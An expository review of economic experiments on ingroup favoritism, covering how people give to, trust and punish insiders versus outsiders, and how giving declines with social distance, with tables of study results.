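The men treated insiders differently even when they could expect no repayment, which is evidence against a narrow version of the expectation view. The results also don't fit the view that people simply put extra weight on insiders' payoffs. Punishment lowers the offender's earnings without raising the victim's, so a person who puts extra weight on insiders' money should spare insider offenders, especially where ties are strongest. The men spared insider offenders in the arbitrary groups but not in the platoons, where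 ties were stronger.

Goette and colleagues think that shared experience makes people feel harm to a comrade more keenly, and that a comrade who behaves badly loses this sympathy. They didn't measure empathy, so this is a guess, though a sensible one. Platoon loyalty differed in kind, not only in strength, from the response to an arbitrary label, so findings about minimal groups may not apply to real ones.

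### How much favoritism varies

Favoritism varies greatly in strength even among real groups. In dictator games with farmers, reported in *The Effect of Group Attachment and Social Position on Prosocial Behavior*, people gave an average of 2.84 units to strangers, 3.07 to people from their own village and 4.07 to members of their own farmer group. The increase over giving to strangers was about five times as large for members of the same farmer group as for people from the same village.

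Nationality seems to matter in most places. *Ingroup favoritism in cooperation in a dynamic intergroup context*, a study of Israeli volleyball players, describes favoritism as ubiquitous, citing Lane's 2016 meta-analysis of economics experiments and a 2021 study of nations by Romano and colleagues. The eye-tracking study *Cognitive processes of ingroup favoritism across 20 countries* (2025) found favoritism in all of them, as predicted in its preregistration, although the size of the effect differed substantially. Overall, facing an insider multiplied the odds of a prosocial choice by 4.57, so someone who would help an outsider half the time would help an insider about 82 percent of the time. Prosocial people discriminated more than selfish ones, a difference that Vyas and colleagues had looked for but not found.

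*Cross-national in-group favoritism in prosocial behavior* (Fiedler, Hellmann and colleagues, 2018) compared five countries using 915 adults, in samples that matched the national populations in age and sex. Each participant divided 100 points, worth one dollar, with a compatriot and with people from three other countries. Compatriots received 11.7 points more than foreigners on average. People in Chile, Colombia, Peru and Venezuela mostly split the money evenly with compatriots but not with foreigners. Americans mostly split it evenly with both and showed less favoritism.

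These results don't establish that Americans care less about their compatriots. The foreign partners were all Latin American, and some participants may have thought they needed the money more. Participants chose for a compatriot first, so some of the gap could come from people giving less as they went along. And since both partners knew each other's nationality, the experiment can't separate caring from habit.

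Favoritism can also change over time. Grimalda, Murtin and colleagues (2026) ran trust games with White, Black and Hispanic Americans in two nationally representative samples, one before the COVID-19 pandemic and one at its start. The extra trust participants placed in their own group fell by about half between the two samples, mainly among White and left-leaning participants. Some theories imply the opposite, that a deadly epidemic should make people favor their own group more.

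Sometimes people show no favoritism on average. In *Conflicting identities and cooperation between groups* (2025), people connected with a mentoring program played a prisoner's dilemma with someone from their own center and someone from another. On average, they cooperated equally with both. Sixty-eight percent made the same choice each time, 16 percent favored their own center, and 16 percent favored the other. The meta-analysis would lead one to expect the strongest favoritism in this kind of game, because the groups were real and each player's outcome depended on the other's choice.

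Some minimal-group experiments have also found no favoritism. Kerr (2017), in *Addressing Replicability Concerns via Adversarial Collaboration*, describes a study by researchers whose earlier minimal-group experiments had produced conflicting results. In 1993 they had 412 students in the United States and Australia allocate points with Tajfel's matrices, and tested whether the conflict came from the country, the use of spoken rather than written instructions, or whether students worked alone or near others. Theories of why people favor insiders rarely mention such details. If these details matter, an experimenter who finds no favoritism under one-sided knowledge needs to check that the same setup produces it under common knowledge.

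### People who show no group bias

Averages hide the people who don't favor anyone. In Chen and Li's main treatment, most participants treated insiders and outsiders alike. Kranton, Pease and colleagues (2012), in *Identity, Group Conflict, and Social Preferences*, looked at such differences directly. They had 141 people from Duke University make dozens of choices between two ways of dividing money, first with unlabeled partners and then with members of minimal and political groups. From these choices they estimated what each person was trying to achieve:

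| Aim | With an unlabeled partner | With an outsider, minimal groups |
|---|---|---|
| The most for oneself | 25% | 35% |
| The largest total | 37% | 13% |
| Fair shares | 33% | 31% |
| Being ahead, even at a cost to oneself | 5% | 21% |

A fifth of participants would pay to put themselves further ahead of an outsider who had done nothing to them, and it is hard to see how they could expect a return for that. This also suggests that people treat outsiders worse than unlabeled strangers, but Vyas and colleagues did not find this with over five times as many participants. One difference between the studies is that everyone at Duke began with the unlabeled strangers. If people became more selfish or competitive over a long session, that order would exaggerate how badly they treat outsiders.

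For the political groups, Kranton and colleagues put each person on the Democratic or Republican side according to their answers to a survey. Democrats and Republicans were more selfish and competitive toward the other side. Independents, whom the researchers had also placed on one side or the other, treated outsiders much like insiders. A label that people don't identify with apparently does little. This is what social identity theory implies, and it is less obvious on the expectation view, since Independents could have expected favors from their assigned side as easily as anyone else. (They may simply have expected less from people whose party they hadn't joined.)

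Some people may be prone to taking sides in general. Vyas and colleagues describe later work by Kranton and coauthors, in which "groupy" people who favored insiders in a political setting tended to do so in minimal groups as well. The preprint *Ingroup favoritism is not time-stable* disputes that this is a lasting trait. The mentoring study also gives reason for doubt, because 16 percent of its participants favored their own center but as many favored the other. Much of what looks like personal bias in a couple of choices may therefore be noise. Collecting dozens of choices per person reduces this problem, but consistency within an afternoon doesn't show that someone would behave the same way a year later.

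### How far each view survives

The strict version of the expectation view, that people favor insiders only when they think they could benefit, seems wrong, because dictators, trustees and third-party punishers favor insiders even though they can get nothing in return. The version based on habit is more plausible, because most of these people knew that others could recognize them as members. But it has trouble explaining why Kajiwara's students and the men in Yamagishi and Mifune's 2009 experiment still favored insiders under one-sided knowledge. If that result holds with real money and large samples, something besides concern for standing in the group must contribute to favoritism.

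The caring view, by contrast, easily explains the favoritism that remains, but not the part that disappears when the recipient can't recognize the giver, unless people care specifically about those who see them as fellow group members. The most plausible reading at present is that people modestly prefer insiders and that expectations add to this preference, in proportions that depend on the game and the group.

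Large cross-country surveys will help only a little in determining whether favoritism remains when no return is possible. The Psychological Science Accelerator's *PSA008*, a registered minimal-group study, was designed to include more than 200 people in each of more than 50 nations. One of its hypotheses, set out in *Large-scale cross-societal examination of real- and minimal-group biases*, is that minimal-group bias is stronger in societies where people trust strangers more, partly because the bias depends on expecting help from fellow members. But its planners concede that trusting people might also trust outsiders more, which would reduce the bias. Trusting societies also differ from others in too many ways for the comparison to isolate the effect of expecting help.

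Experimenters could separate the remaining possibilities with a dictator game that varies what recipients learn. Some would learn the dictator's group and that the dictator had set the amount. Others would learn the dictator's group but receive the money as part of their pay, without hearing that anyone had chosen the amount. The rest would learn that a dictator had chosen the amount, but not the dictator's group.

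| Why the dictator favors insiders | Recipient knows group and choice | Recipient knows group only | Recipient knows choice only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cares about all insiders | Favoritism | Favoritism | Favoritism |
| Cares about insiders who recognize the dictator as one of them | Favoritism | Favoritism | None |
| Guards standing in the group | Favoritism | None | None |

The middle case matters most because the recipient recognizes a fellow member but has no gift to judge. One could still argue that recognition alone triggers a habit of exchange. To test this, the experimenters would have to let people play many rounds in which they could see that they never received anything from their group. Favoritism should fade if it comes from a habit of exchange, but there is no particular reason to expect that if it comes from a preference for insiders.

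## Punishing insiders and outsiders

People who favor their own group will give its members more, but they could punish its selfish members either more leniently or more harshly. Letting a selfish insider keep the money is a kind of gift, but it also hurts the rest of the group, because a norm of sharing won't last long if members can break it without being punished.

The weights that describe giving fairly well don't explain punishment on their own. Suppose a bystander can pay 1 to take 3 from someone. Punishing an insider changes the bystander's utility by $-1 - 3\alpha$, and punishing an outsider changes it by $-1 - 3\gamma$. Nobody with positive weights would do either. Someone with $\gamma$ below $-1/3$ would punish outsiders, but would do so regardless of how they had behaved. Since bystanders mostly punish people who have been selfish, they must get something out of punishing a selfish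 act, such as an outlet for anger. If this is worth $r$ to them, they punish an insider when $r$ exceeds $1 + 3\alpha$ and an outsider when $r$ exceeds $1 + 3\gamma$. With $\alpha = 0.5$ and $\gamma = 0.3$, $r$ must exceed 2.5 for them to punish an insider but only 1.9 for an outsider.

Anger may also depend on who suffered. With two groups there are four pairings of offender and victim, and the possible motives imply different amounts of punishment in each:

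| Bystander's motive | Insider harms insider | Insider harms outsider | Outsider harms insider | Outsider harms outsider |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anger, softened by care for insiders | Less | Less | More | More |
| The same, with extra anger when the victim is an insider | Middling | Least | Most | Middling |
| Upholding the group's own norms | Most | Little | Little | Little |
| Fear of being the next victim | More | Less | More | Less |
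| Spite toward outsiders | None | None | Some, even without an offense | Some, even without an offense |

Bounded generalized reciprocity suggests that people punish to uphold their group's norms. Insiders who take without giving damage the pool of help that members rely on, while outsiders were never part of it. *Group membership and adolescents' third-party punishment* calls this the norms focused hypothesis and contrasts it with the mere preferences hypothesis, on which people punish insiders more leniently because they like them.

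Krasnow (2016) argues that someone who mistreats another person may later mistreat you or people you value, and the prediction about fear follows from this idea. If the victim belongs to your group, you are in much the same position toward the offender as the victim was, whichever group the offender comes from. Spite is closest to the evolutionary account, since Choi and Bowles's parochial agents are hostile to every outsider. But a group that has to defend itself would also have reason to single out outsiders who attack its members.

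### The victim's group

*Beware of the Others?* (2006) describes an experiment in Papua New Guinea in which Helen Bernhard, Urs Fischbacher and Ernst Fehr tested all four pairings. They recruited players from two indigenous groups that were not hostile to each other. The dictator received 10 kina, a good day's wages, and decided how much to give to the recipient. The punisher had 5 kina and could spend up to 2 on punishing the dictator, who lost 3 kina for each one spent. Players knew the others' groups but not their names. Before learning how much the dictator had given, the punisher stated a response to every possible gift.

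A dictator who kept everything and received the full punishment ended up with 4 kina, 1 less than from an even split. If the punisher spent only 1 kina, the dictator ended up with 7, 2 more than from an even split.

In every pairing, punishers spent more when the dictator had given less. They spent the most to punish outsiders who had shortchanged an insider, and somewhat less when all three players came from the same group. They spent much less when the victim was an outsider, whether the dictator was an insider or not.

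When the victim was from their own group, punishers were more lenient toward insiders than outsiders, but the victim's group made a bigger difference than the offender's. Punishers spent the most on punishing outsiders, which they would not have done if they had only wanted to uphold their own group's norms. They also went easy on outsiders who shortchanged other outsiders, which makes spite an unlikely motive. Extra anger on behalf of insider victims fits the results well. Fear also explains most of the pattern, but not why outsiders were punished more than insiders for the same offense. Bernhard and her coauthors also suggest that a group known for retaliating is safer from outside attack.

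Dictators correctly expected punishers from their own group to be more lenient, so they were less likely to share evenly when the punisher came from that group.

The Swiss platoons showed a similar concern for insider victims, but the men grouped by arbitrary numbers did not, which suggests that only real groups produce it. Butler, Conzo and Leroch (2014) challenged this conclusion in *Social Identity and Punishment*. They had students in Rome draw red or blue chips to form two groups. A dictator could split 30 euros evenly or keep 22 and give 8, and observers stated the most they would pay to take one euro from an unfair dictator. The experimenters then drew a price at random and charged it only if it was no higher than the stated amount, so observers had nothing to gain by misstating it. A one-euro fine couldn't restore fairness or make an unfair split unprofitable, so the stated amounts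 should mainly reflect how wrong observers thought the act was.

| Dictator | Recipient | Average amount observers would pay |
|---|---|---|
| Outsider | Insider | 47 cents |
| Outsider | Outsider | 40 cents |
| Insider | Outsider | 39 cents |
| Insider | Insider | 33 cents |
| No groups (separate control) | No groups | 31 cents |

Again, observers most wanted to punish an outsider who had shortchanged an insider. Butler and colleagues conclude that even a minimal group creates some empathy between its members. They contrast this explanation with a model in which observers dislike inequality and give more weight to insiders' earnings. In that model, an insider's unfair lead seems larger, so observers should pay more to reduce it. But when the victim was an insider, observers paid less to punish insiders than outsiders.

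However, the evidence for empathy is weaker than it looks. Averaged over both kinds of dictator, observers would pay 40 cents to punish when the victim was an insider and 39.5 cents when the victim was an outsider. The dictator's group made more difference: observers would pay 36 cents to punish an insider and 43.5 cents to punish an outsider. Leniency toward insider dictators can explain this without any special sympathy for insider victims. Empathy also does not explain why observers were least willing to punish an insider who had shortchanged another insider, a result that Butler and colleagues call a puzzle.

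A small study of nationality found a result closer to the one from Papua New Guinea. Morese, Rabellino and colleagues (2016), in *Group Membership Modulates the Neural Circuitry Underlying Third Party Punishment*, analyzed the choices of 21 Italian men who watched Italian and Chinese players divide money. The men spent more to punish an Italian who had shortchanged another Italian than one who had shortchanged a Chinese player. For unfair divisions, no other difference between pairings of nationalities was significant, which is unsurprising with so few participants.

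### Leniency toward insiders, severity toward outsiders

When people punish outsiders more than insiders, they may be treating insiders leniently, outsiders severely, or both. Schiller, Baumgartner and Knoch (2014), in *Intergroup bias in third-party punishment stems from both ingroup favoritism and outgroup discrimination*, separated leniency from severity by adding offenders who belonged to neither group. Their 89 participants followed a football club or a political party. Each saw decisions from a prisoner's dilemma between an insider and a second player, who supported a rival club or party, was unaffiliated, or was another insider. For each decision, participants had 10 points, and each point they spent took three points from the second player.

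| Player's group | Spent if the player defected against a cooperating insider | Spent if both players cooperated | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rival | 3.85 | 0.93 | 2.92 |
| Neither | 2.61 | 0.19 | 2.42 |
| Own | 1.99 | 0.11 | 1.88 |

Defectors from the rival group received 1.24 points more punishment than unaffiliated defectors, and defectors from the participant's own group received 0.62 less. By this measure, two thirds of the bias was severity toward rivals. But participants also spent 0.74 points more punishing cooperative rivals than cooperative unaffiliated players. If that ill will was equally strong when rivals defected, only about 0.50 points of the extra severity was a response to the defection itself. Leniency toward insiders, measured the same way, was about equal at 0.54 points.

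Participants then rated what had motivated them. Those who felt a stronger wish for retribution against rivals than against unaffiliated defectors, or who expected more satisfaction from punishing a rival, also punished rivals more severely. The wish to improve the offender's future behavior was not correlated with extra severity toward rivals ($r = 0.01$), but it was correlated with leniency toward insiders ($r = 0.30$). If participants had punished rivals to uphold a norm, their extra severity would probably have been correlated with a wish to reform them.

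In Rome, too, punishment in the control group was closer to what observers gave insiders than to what they gave outsiders. This differs from the pattern for giving, where Balliet and colleagues' meta-analysis found that the bias came mainly from better treatment of insiders. Rivalry may explain the severity among the football and party supporters, but it can't explain the result with red and blue chips.

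### Children

Jillian Jordan, Katherine McAuliffe and Felix Warneken studied how early group bias in punishment appears. They formed new groups of 6- and 8-year-olds in the laboratory and let the children give up some of their own resources to punish selfish sharing. According to the abstract reprinted by Bownds (2014), punishment was already biased by age 6. Harvard Gazette's *Fighting unfairness* (2014) reports that by age 8, children were more likely to step in against selfishness whether or not the victim belonged to their group.

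This suggests that children start by protecting their own group and later extend the norm of fair sharing to others, though comparing two age groups can't show how or why the change happens, and adults in Papua New Guinea still spent much less on behalf of outsiders. *Across six societies children engage in costly third-party punishment of unfair sharing* (McAuliffe, Bangayan and colleagues, 2025) reports the same basic willingness to punish in a study of 535 children aged 5 to 15 from six societies, so it is not peculiar to American children.

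Whether children are harder on outsiders is less certain. Gonzalez‐Gadea, Dominguez and Petroni (2022), in *Decisions and mechanisms of intergroup bias in children's third‐party punishment*, tested 124 children aged 6 to 11. As in the experiment by Jordan and her coauthors, the children stepped in more often for insider victims. But they preferred to punish selfish insiders, whereas Jordan and her coauthors had found more punishment of selfish outsiders.

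### When people are harder on their own

Some adults also punish insiders more than outsiders. Shinada, Yamagishi and Ohmura, in *False friends are worse than bitter enemies* (2004), predicted that people who cooperate themselves would do this. Someone who punishes a cheat gives something up and benefits the cheat's whole group, so the researchers regarded punishment as another form of cooperation, which they expected people to direct at their own group.

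Eighty-seven Hokkaido University students each played a gift-giving game in what seemed to be two groups of four, one from the student's own faculty and one from another, but the other seven players were fictitious. Givers had 200 yen each, and the recipient got double whatever they gave. After two rounds, each student became an observer and saw what three members of each group had given to fellow members. One player had given only 50 yen, and the researchers varied whether this cheat was an insider or an outsider. For each yen students spent, they could take three yen from any player.

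About half of the students had given everything in the second round. When the cheat was an insider, these cooperators directed an average of 50 percent of their punishment money at that person, compared with 25 percent when the cheat was an outsider. Students who had given less directed 22 percent at an insider and 45 percent at an outsider.

The cooperators' behavior conflicts with the Papua New Guinea results less than it seems to. Everyone in the gift-giving game gave only within their own group, so anyone who cheated had cheated a fellow member. In Papua New Guinea, too, punishers spent more to punish an insider who had shortchanged an insider than an outsider who had shortchanged another outsider. The cooperators may have been protecting fellow members rather than holding insiders to a higher standard. The behavior of the less generous students is harder to reconcile with either motive.

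Social psychologists have found a related tendency, the black sheep effect, in which people judge a deviant insider more harshly than an outsider who has done the same thing. *The black sheep effect* gives the usual explanation, which is that members who disown a deviant can go on thinking well of their group. On this account, the attachment that leads people to favor well-behaved insiders also leads them to condemn deviant ones.

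Harsher judgment doesn't always lead to harsher punishment. Rullo, Presaghi and Livi (2015), in *Reactions to Ingroup and Outgroup Deviants*, put 52 students into minimal groups for a competitive game in which one player behaved aggressively. Students rated an aggressive insider worse than an aggressive outsider, but they didn't retaliate more against the insider. Sinclair-Thompson and Hunter (2026), in *Intragroup Judgements of Norm Violators Under the Threat of COVID-19*, found that people judged insiders who broke pandemic rules more harshly than insiders who kept them. Neither threat nor social identity affected this. Both targets were insiders, so the comparison doesn't test whether people are harder on insiders than on outsiders.

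Whether people punish insiders or outsiders more harshly may depend partly on how certain they are of guilt. Schiller and colleagues describe a study by Jan-Willem van Prooijen in which people judged outsiders more harshly when guilt was uncertain, and insiders more harshly when it was certain. In a simultaneous prisoner's dilemma, a defector may have feared exploitation, so bystanders can give an insider the benefit of the doubt. This can't be the whole explanation, because a dictator game offers no such excuse, yet punishers in Papua New Guinea were still more lenient toward insiders who shortchanged an insider than toward outsiders who did the same.

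Butler and colleagues suggest that a group punishes its own members more when they break a norm that is central to its identity. Few laboratory groups have such norms, which could be one reason harsher treatment of insiders is uncommon. The study of adolescents cites reviews and meta-analyses in which children, adolescents and adults were all more likely to punish outsiders.

### Norm enforcement, fear or spite

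In *The Influence of Social Relationships on Third-Party Punishment*, Xiang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) looked for evidence of fear by asking Chinese students to imagine one person dividing 100 yuan unfairly with another, with friends and strangers in these roles. The student could spend up to 50 yuan to take twice the amount spent from the divider. When the victim was a stranger, students punished a friend less than they punished a stranger. But they punished a friend more if the victim was also that friend's friend.

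Xiang and colleagues explain that someone who cheats one friend might cheat another, while someone who cheats a stranger may still treat friends well. In a further experiment, students punished more when they and the victim were both friends of the offender or both strangers to the offender. In the final experiment, students felt more threatened in these cases, which statistically explained part of their harsher punishment.

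Other explanations fit these results too. Cheating a friend betrays a friendship, which many people would consider worse than cheating a stranger. The students also rated themselves as much more similar to the victim when both had the same relationship to the offender (5.7 against 2.5 on a seven-point scale), so they may have felt sympathy rather than fear. The researchers measured how threatened the students felt but didn't vary it separately. In anonymous one-shot games, the offender can't do anything to the punisher later. Fear could influence punishment there only as a habit, much like the concern for reputation that Yamagishi proposes.

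In ultimatum games, the responder is the one who gets the low offer, so sympathy for another victim plays no part. Reimers, Kappo and colleagues (2019), in *Endogenous testosterone correlates with parochial altruism in relation to costly punishment*, sorted 61 men into minimal groups after a maze task and had each respond to 40 offers. The men rejected offers from outsiders more often than offers from insiders. Another 34 men more often rejected offers from supporters of parties they liked less. But *The black sheep effect* cites a study by Mendoza, Lane and Amodio in which people punished insiders more harshly for unfair bargaining offers, so these games don't settle which group people punish more, either.

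It is also hard to tell from a rejected offer whether the responder acted out of anger or spite. A responder who refuses 2 points out of 10 gives up 2 and takes 8 from the proposer, which punishes unfairness but also closes a gap of 6. Refusing an equal split would tell us more about the motive, because both players would lose 5. Offers of 4 are fairly close to an equal split. In an earlier study of football fans that Reimers and colleagues describe, men with high testosterone rejected such offers from outsiders more readily when the groups were competing for a bonus. Since proposers typically offer about 40 percent, it is hard to see which norm those outsiders had broken.

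The clearest evidence of spite is that people pay to hurt outsiders who have behaved well. The football and party supporters spent 0.93 points punishing cooperative rivals, about a quarter of what they spent on rivals who defected. Ten of the Italian men punished some fair players, and they punished Chinese players who had been fair to another Chinese player more than those who had been fair to an Italian. Army platoon members punished cooperative outsiders when their platoons were competing. Spite therefore seems real but limited, and rivalry or competition probably strengthens it.

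Envy may explain some of this punishment. Arini, Wiggs and Kenward (2021) cite evidence that bystanders punish unfairness more out of envy of the offender's money than out of anger on the victim's behalf. In the experiment by Schiller and colleagues, cooperative players had earned 40 points, while participants had 10 to spend per decision. But participants took almost nothing from insiders and unaffiliated players who had earned the same amount, so any envy was directed mostly at rivals.

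Shinada and colleagues likewise suspect that people punish insiders out of moral outrage and outsiders to get ahead of them. In their experiment, students who felt angrier about cheating tended to spend more on punishing an insider, though the link was only marginally significant. There was no such link for outsiders. They also describe an unpublished version in which each yen spent on punishment took only one yen from the target, so punishing no longer improved the punisher's relative position. Students in that version punished outsiders much less, but their punishment of insiders barely changed.

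This supports spite as an explanation, but the change also made punishment three times as expensive for the same damage. People might be willing to pay less to discipline outsiders than insiders. Butler and colleagues note that Chen and Li had found that punishment of outsiders was more sensitive to cost.

The motive for punishment affects how people respond to it. Shinada and colleagues point out that insiders can take a fine as pressure to cooperate, while outsiders are likely to see it as an attack and may retaliate. The political scientists James Fearon and David Laitin showed that groups can also keep the peace if each punishes its own members for harming outsiders. The students in Rome would pay 39 cents to punish an insider who had shortchanged an outsider, more than they would pay if the victim was another insider. In Papua New Guinea, where the groups were real, punishers spent much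 less to punish insiders who had shortchanged outsiders than to punish those who had shortchanged other insiders.

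## How giving falls with social distance

The experiments so far divided other people into insiders and outsiders. But people usually feel closer to a sister than to a colleague, and closer to a colleague than to an acquaintance, even if all three belong to the same group. If concern for others declines gradually with social distance, a group label may only be a rough indicator of how close someone is. If concern instead drops sharply at the group's boundary, membership must have an effect that closeness can't explain.

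### The hundred closest people

Psychologists use the term social distance for how close or remote one person's relationship with another is. People tend to give up less for someone as that distance grows, which is called social discounting. Bryan Jones and Howard Rachlin measured it in *Social Discounting* (2006) by having people imagine a list of the hundred people closest to them. Number 1 is a best friend or close relative, and number 100 might be someone they recognize but couldn't name.

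Participants then make a series of choices about the person at a given rank. *Generalizability is not optional* (Tiokhin, Hackman and colleagues, 2019) describes a typical version, in which they first choose between 85 dollars for themselves and 75 dollars for person number 20. The selfish amount then drops in steps of ten dollars until it reaches 5. Someone who keeps 75 dollars but passes up 65 is willing to forgo about 70 dollars for that person.

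Jones and Rachlin found that the amounts followed a hyperbola:

$v = \dfrac{V}{1 + kN}$

Here $v$ is the amount a person will forgo and $N$ is the recipient's rank on the list. $V$ is the undiscounted value of the reward, or what the person would forgo at distance zero. The constant $k$ measures how steeply generosity falls, so a larger $k$ means the person will forgo less for people further down the list.

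Suppose that $V$ is 75 dollars and $k$ is 0.05. The person would forgo about 71 dollars for number 1, 37.50 for number 20 and 12.50 for number 100. The amount halves by rank $1/k$, which is 20 here, but doesn't halve again until rank 60. Most of the fall therefore happens among friends and relatives, and the curve is nearly flat among distant acquaintances.

According to *Quantitative Cross-Cultural Similarities and Differences in Social Discounting for Gains and Losses*, the hyperbola fitted Jones and Rachlin's data better than an exponential curve, $v = Ve^{-kN}$, which falls by the same proportion with each step in rank. The choice of curve matters most for socially distant people. An exponential curve that started at 75 dollars and also reached 37.50 dollars at rank 20 would fall to only 2.34 dollars at rank 100.

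The illustrative $k$ is realistic. *What Makes You Generous?* reports a $k$ of 0.044 for Chinese participants who grew up in the countryside and 0.074 for those who grew up in cities. The rural participants' generosity therefore halved by about rank 23, and the urban participants' by about rank 14.

Average giving can decline smoothly with social distance even if each person's giving does not. If everyone gave generously to an inner circle and nothing to anyone else, but the circles differed in size, the average would still slope gently downward. To rule this out, researchers have to compare how much the same person gives to several people at different distances.

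### Friends, friends of friends and strangers

Saying that one would give up money for a friend is easier than doing it. In *The 1/d law of giving* (2010), Goeree, McConnell and colleagues used real money and a real network of friends at a girls' school in Pasadena, California. They asked each girl to name up to five friends, and defined the distance between two girls as the number of links in the shortest chain of friendships connecting them. A friend is at distance 1 and a friend of a friend is at distance 2.

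Four months later, fifth and sixth graders played dictator games with six dollars. Each girl received ten sheets, each naming a different recipient: three friends, three friends of friends and four more socially distant girls. A die roll determined which sheet counted. Recipients didn't learn who had given them money, and everyone took home a sealed envelope with her total earnings.

Giving followed a simple rule. At distance $d$, the share of the money that a girl gave was roughly

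$\text{share} = \dfrac{1}{6}\left(1 + \dfrac{2}{d}\right)$

This gives a friend half of the money, a friend of a friend a third, and a girl at distance 3 about 28 percent. The share never falls below a sixth, however distant the recipient is. In McConnell (2010), *Social Interactions and Giving*, a thesis that describes the experiment more fully, offers at distance 3 or more averaged 18 percent, and 36 percent of them were zero.

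A statistical model with only the girls' personal characteristics, such as height, race and shyness, explained 5 percent of the variation in offers. Adding social distance and other network measures raised this to 29 percent. Girls also offered less to friends lower on their lists, by about 5 percent of the six dollars for each place. This makes it unlikely that giving simply drops once, between friends and everyone else.

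The girls may have been generous to friends because they cared about them or because friends return favors. In *Directed Altruism and Enforced Reciprocity in Social Networks*, Leider, Möbius and colleagues (2009) separated these motives among Harvard undergraduates. In one experiment, students divided 50 tokens between themselves and named students at various social distances, or an unnamed student from their own dormitory. Each student made 36 such decisions, only one of which counted.

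In the anonymous condition, neither student learned which decision had counted, so a friend couldn't tell how generous the giver had been. In the revealed condition, both found out. Any extra generosity toward friends in the revealed condition should therefore reflect what might happen between them later. When each token was worth 10 cents to the giver and 30 cents to the recipient, students passed these average numbers of tokens:

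| Recipient | Anonymous | Revealed |
|---|---|---|
| Friend | 19.2 | 24.3 |
| Friend of a friend | 16.8 | 21.7 |
| Distance 3 | 15.1 | 19.8 |
| Distance 4 | 12.2 | 14.8 |
| Nameless student from the same dormitory | 17.4 | 19.9 |

Friends received more even when the choice stayed secret. After adjusting for the many students who gave nothing, Leider and colleagues estimated the gap between a friend and a distant student at about 9 tokens, or 52 percent of the average gift to a nameless student. Revealing the choice added another 24 percent for friends. On these figures, caring about friends mattered about twice as much as expecting something back, although a habit of helping friends could also explain some of the anonymous giving.

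Givers seem to have actually calculated what they would gain from being repaid. If one friend passes a token and the other later returns the favor on the same terms, each gives up 10 cents and gains 30, so both come out 20 cents ahead. In another version, a token was worth 30 cents to the giver and only 10 to the recipient, so the same exchange would have cost each friend 20 cents. Revealing the choice raised gifts a little in that version too, but no more for friends than for strangers.

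Leider and colleagues' theory of enforced reciprocity implies this pattern. Failing to return a visible favor puts the friendship at risk, so friends can safely grant favors that leave both better off. If students had mainly wanted to look generous to their friends, they should have given friends more under either exchange rate. In a separate game, students stated how much they would pay for someone else to receive 30 dollars. Revealing the choice also had more effect when the student and the recipient were connected through more separate paths in the network, which fits the theory because people who share many other friends have more to lose by cheating each other.

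*What Do We Expect from Our Friends?* (2009) reports that recipients correctly predicted how much more friends would give them than strangers would, but couldn't tell which givers were generous in general.

### Distance from the experimenter

In this literature, "social distance" also refers to how isolated givers are from anyone who might judge them. In 1996, Elizabeth Hoffman, Kevin McCabe and Vernon Smith defined it as the degree of reciprocity that people believe exists in an interaction. They ran four versions of a ten-dollar dictator game, which EconPort's *Social Distance and Other-Regarding Behaviors in Dictator Games* describes.

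In the most isolated version, dictators took an envelope to the back of the room, removed as many of the ten $1 bills as they liked and replaced them with blank slips so that every envelope stayed equally thick. A paid student monitored the process. Two of the 14 envelopes held only blank slips from the start, so even if every envelope came back without money, nobody could be sure that a particular dictator had taken any. The second version had no monitor, and every envelope started with money. In the third, the experimenter opened each envelope and recorded who had given what. In the fourth, dictators wrote down their decision and collected their money directly from the experimenter.

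Offers rose as isolation decreased, though most differences between individual versions were not significant. Hoffman, McCabe and Smith (1999) note in *Social Distance and Other-Regarding Behavior in Dictator Games: Reply* that under double-blind conditions, over 60 percent of dictators kept everything and none gave away half. They take the 1996 results to show that people bring their experience of repeated dealings into the laboratory, and that small cues about being observed change how relevant this experience seems.

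Bohnet and Frey, in *Social Distance and Other-Regarding Behavior in Dictator Games: Comment* (1999), objected that closeness can make people generous without any thought of exchange. They had first-semester economics students in Zurich divide 13 Swiss francs in secret, so that not even the experimenter knew what anyone had given. The only thing they varied was what the two players knew about each other:

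| What players knew | Average offer | Kept everything | Gave exactly half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 26% | 28% | 25% |
| Dictator saw the recipient | 35% | 11% | 39% |
| Dictator also heard about the recipient's studies, origins and hobbies | 52% | 0% | 16% |
| Both saw each other | 50% | 0% | 71% |

In Bohnet and Frey's experiment, dictators who had heard a few facts about the recipient gave away half on average, even though the recipient didn't know who they were and so couldn't repay them or hold a grudge. When both players could see each other, most dictators split equally, as Bohnet and Frey had expected from a norm of exchange. Offers varied much more when only the dictator knew who the other player was, as one would expect if some recipients aroused more sympathy than others.

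Only 18 to 39 dictators took part in each version, and seeing a face might trigger a habit of reciprocity even when the other person can't respond. But the students' average gift roughly doubled even though they all belonged to the same group throughout. That effect is far larger than the effect of most minimal-group labels.

### Places where the curve is flat

Some researchers treat social discounting as almost a law of human behavior. Tiokhin and colleagues found that 40 of the 43 groups in comparable studies were university students or Americans, so they tested 200 people in rural Bangladesh and 44 in rural Indonesia, along with 40 American undergraduates.

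Because many villagers could read only a little, the researchers changed the task considerably. Participants listed the 20 people they felt closest to outside their own household and ranked them using cards or photographs. For the people ranked 1, 2, 5, 10 and 20, they then chose between tickets that paid themselves and tickets that paid the other person. The stakes were worth between half a day's and a full day's wage, paid in rice in Bangladesh and in money elsewhere. Participants chose behind a screen.

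The researchers summarized each person's choices in a generosity score. Their statistical model implies these scores toward an unrelated recipient who is needier than the giver:

| Participants | Score at rank 1 | Score at rank 20 | Change if the recipient is less needy than the giver |
|---|---|---|---|
| American students | 0.71 | 0.41 | −0.19 |
| Bangladeshi villagers | 0.15 | 0.15 | −0.13 |
| Indonesian villagers | 0.67 | 0.64 | −0.31 |

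Generosity fell with social distance only among the Americans. In Bangladesh and Indonesia, need affected generosity, but closeness made no measurable difference. The finding is similar to that in the two Colombian communities, where people's views about who needed money partly explained whom they took it from.

Villagers may have misunderstood the task. Of those who gave anything, 80 percent in Bangladesh and all in Indonesia switched back and forth between selfish and generous choices as the selfish amount changed. Tiokhin and colleagues reply that inconsistent participants behaved much like consistent ones. That is reassuring for Bangladesh, but Indonesia had no consistent givers for comparison.

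The ranks also stop at 20. Giving could be flat among a villager's 20 closest friends and neighbors and still drop sharply beyond them, at the edge of a circle or community. The results are therefore clearer evidence against a universal hyperbolic decline than against favoritism.

Other studies suggest that the effect of social distance on giving depends on the people and the kind of tie. In Buchan, Croson and Johnson (2006), *Let's get personal*, greater distance made people less generous in the United States but had different effects in the three other countries. *Directed Generosity and Network Formation* mapped friendship, economic exchange and other ties in a rural village, and found that distance affected gifts only in the network of friends.

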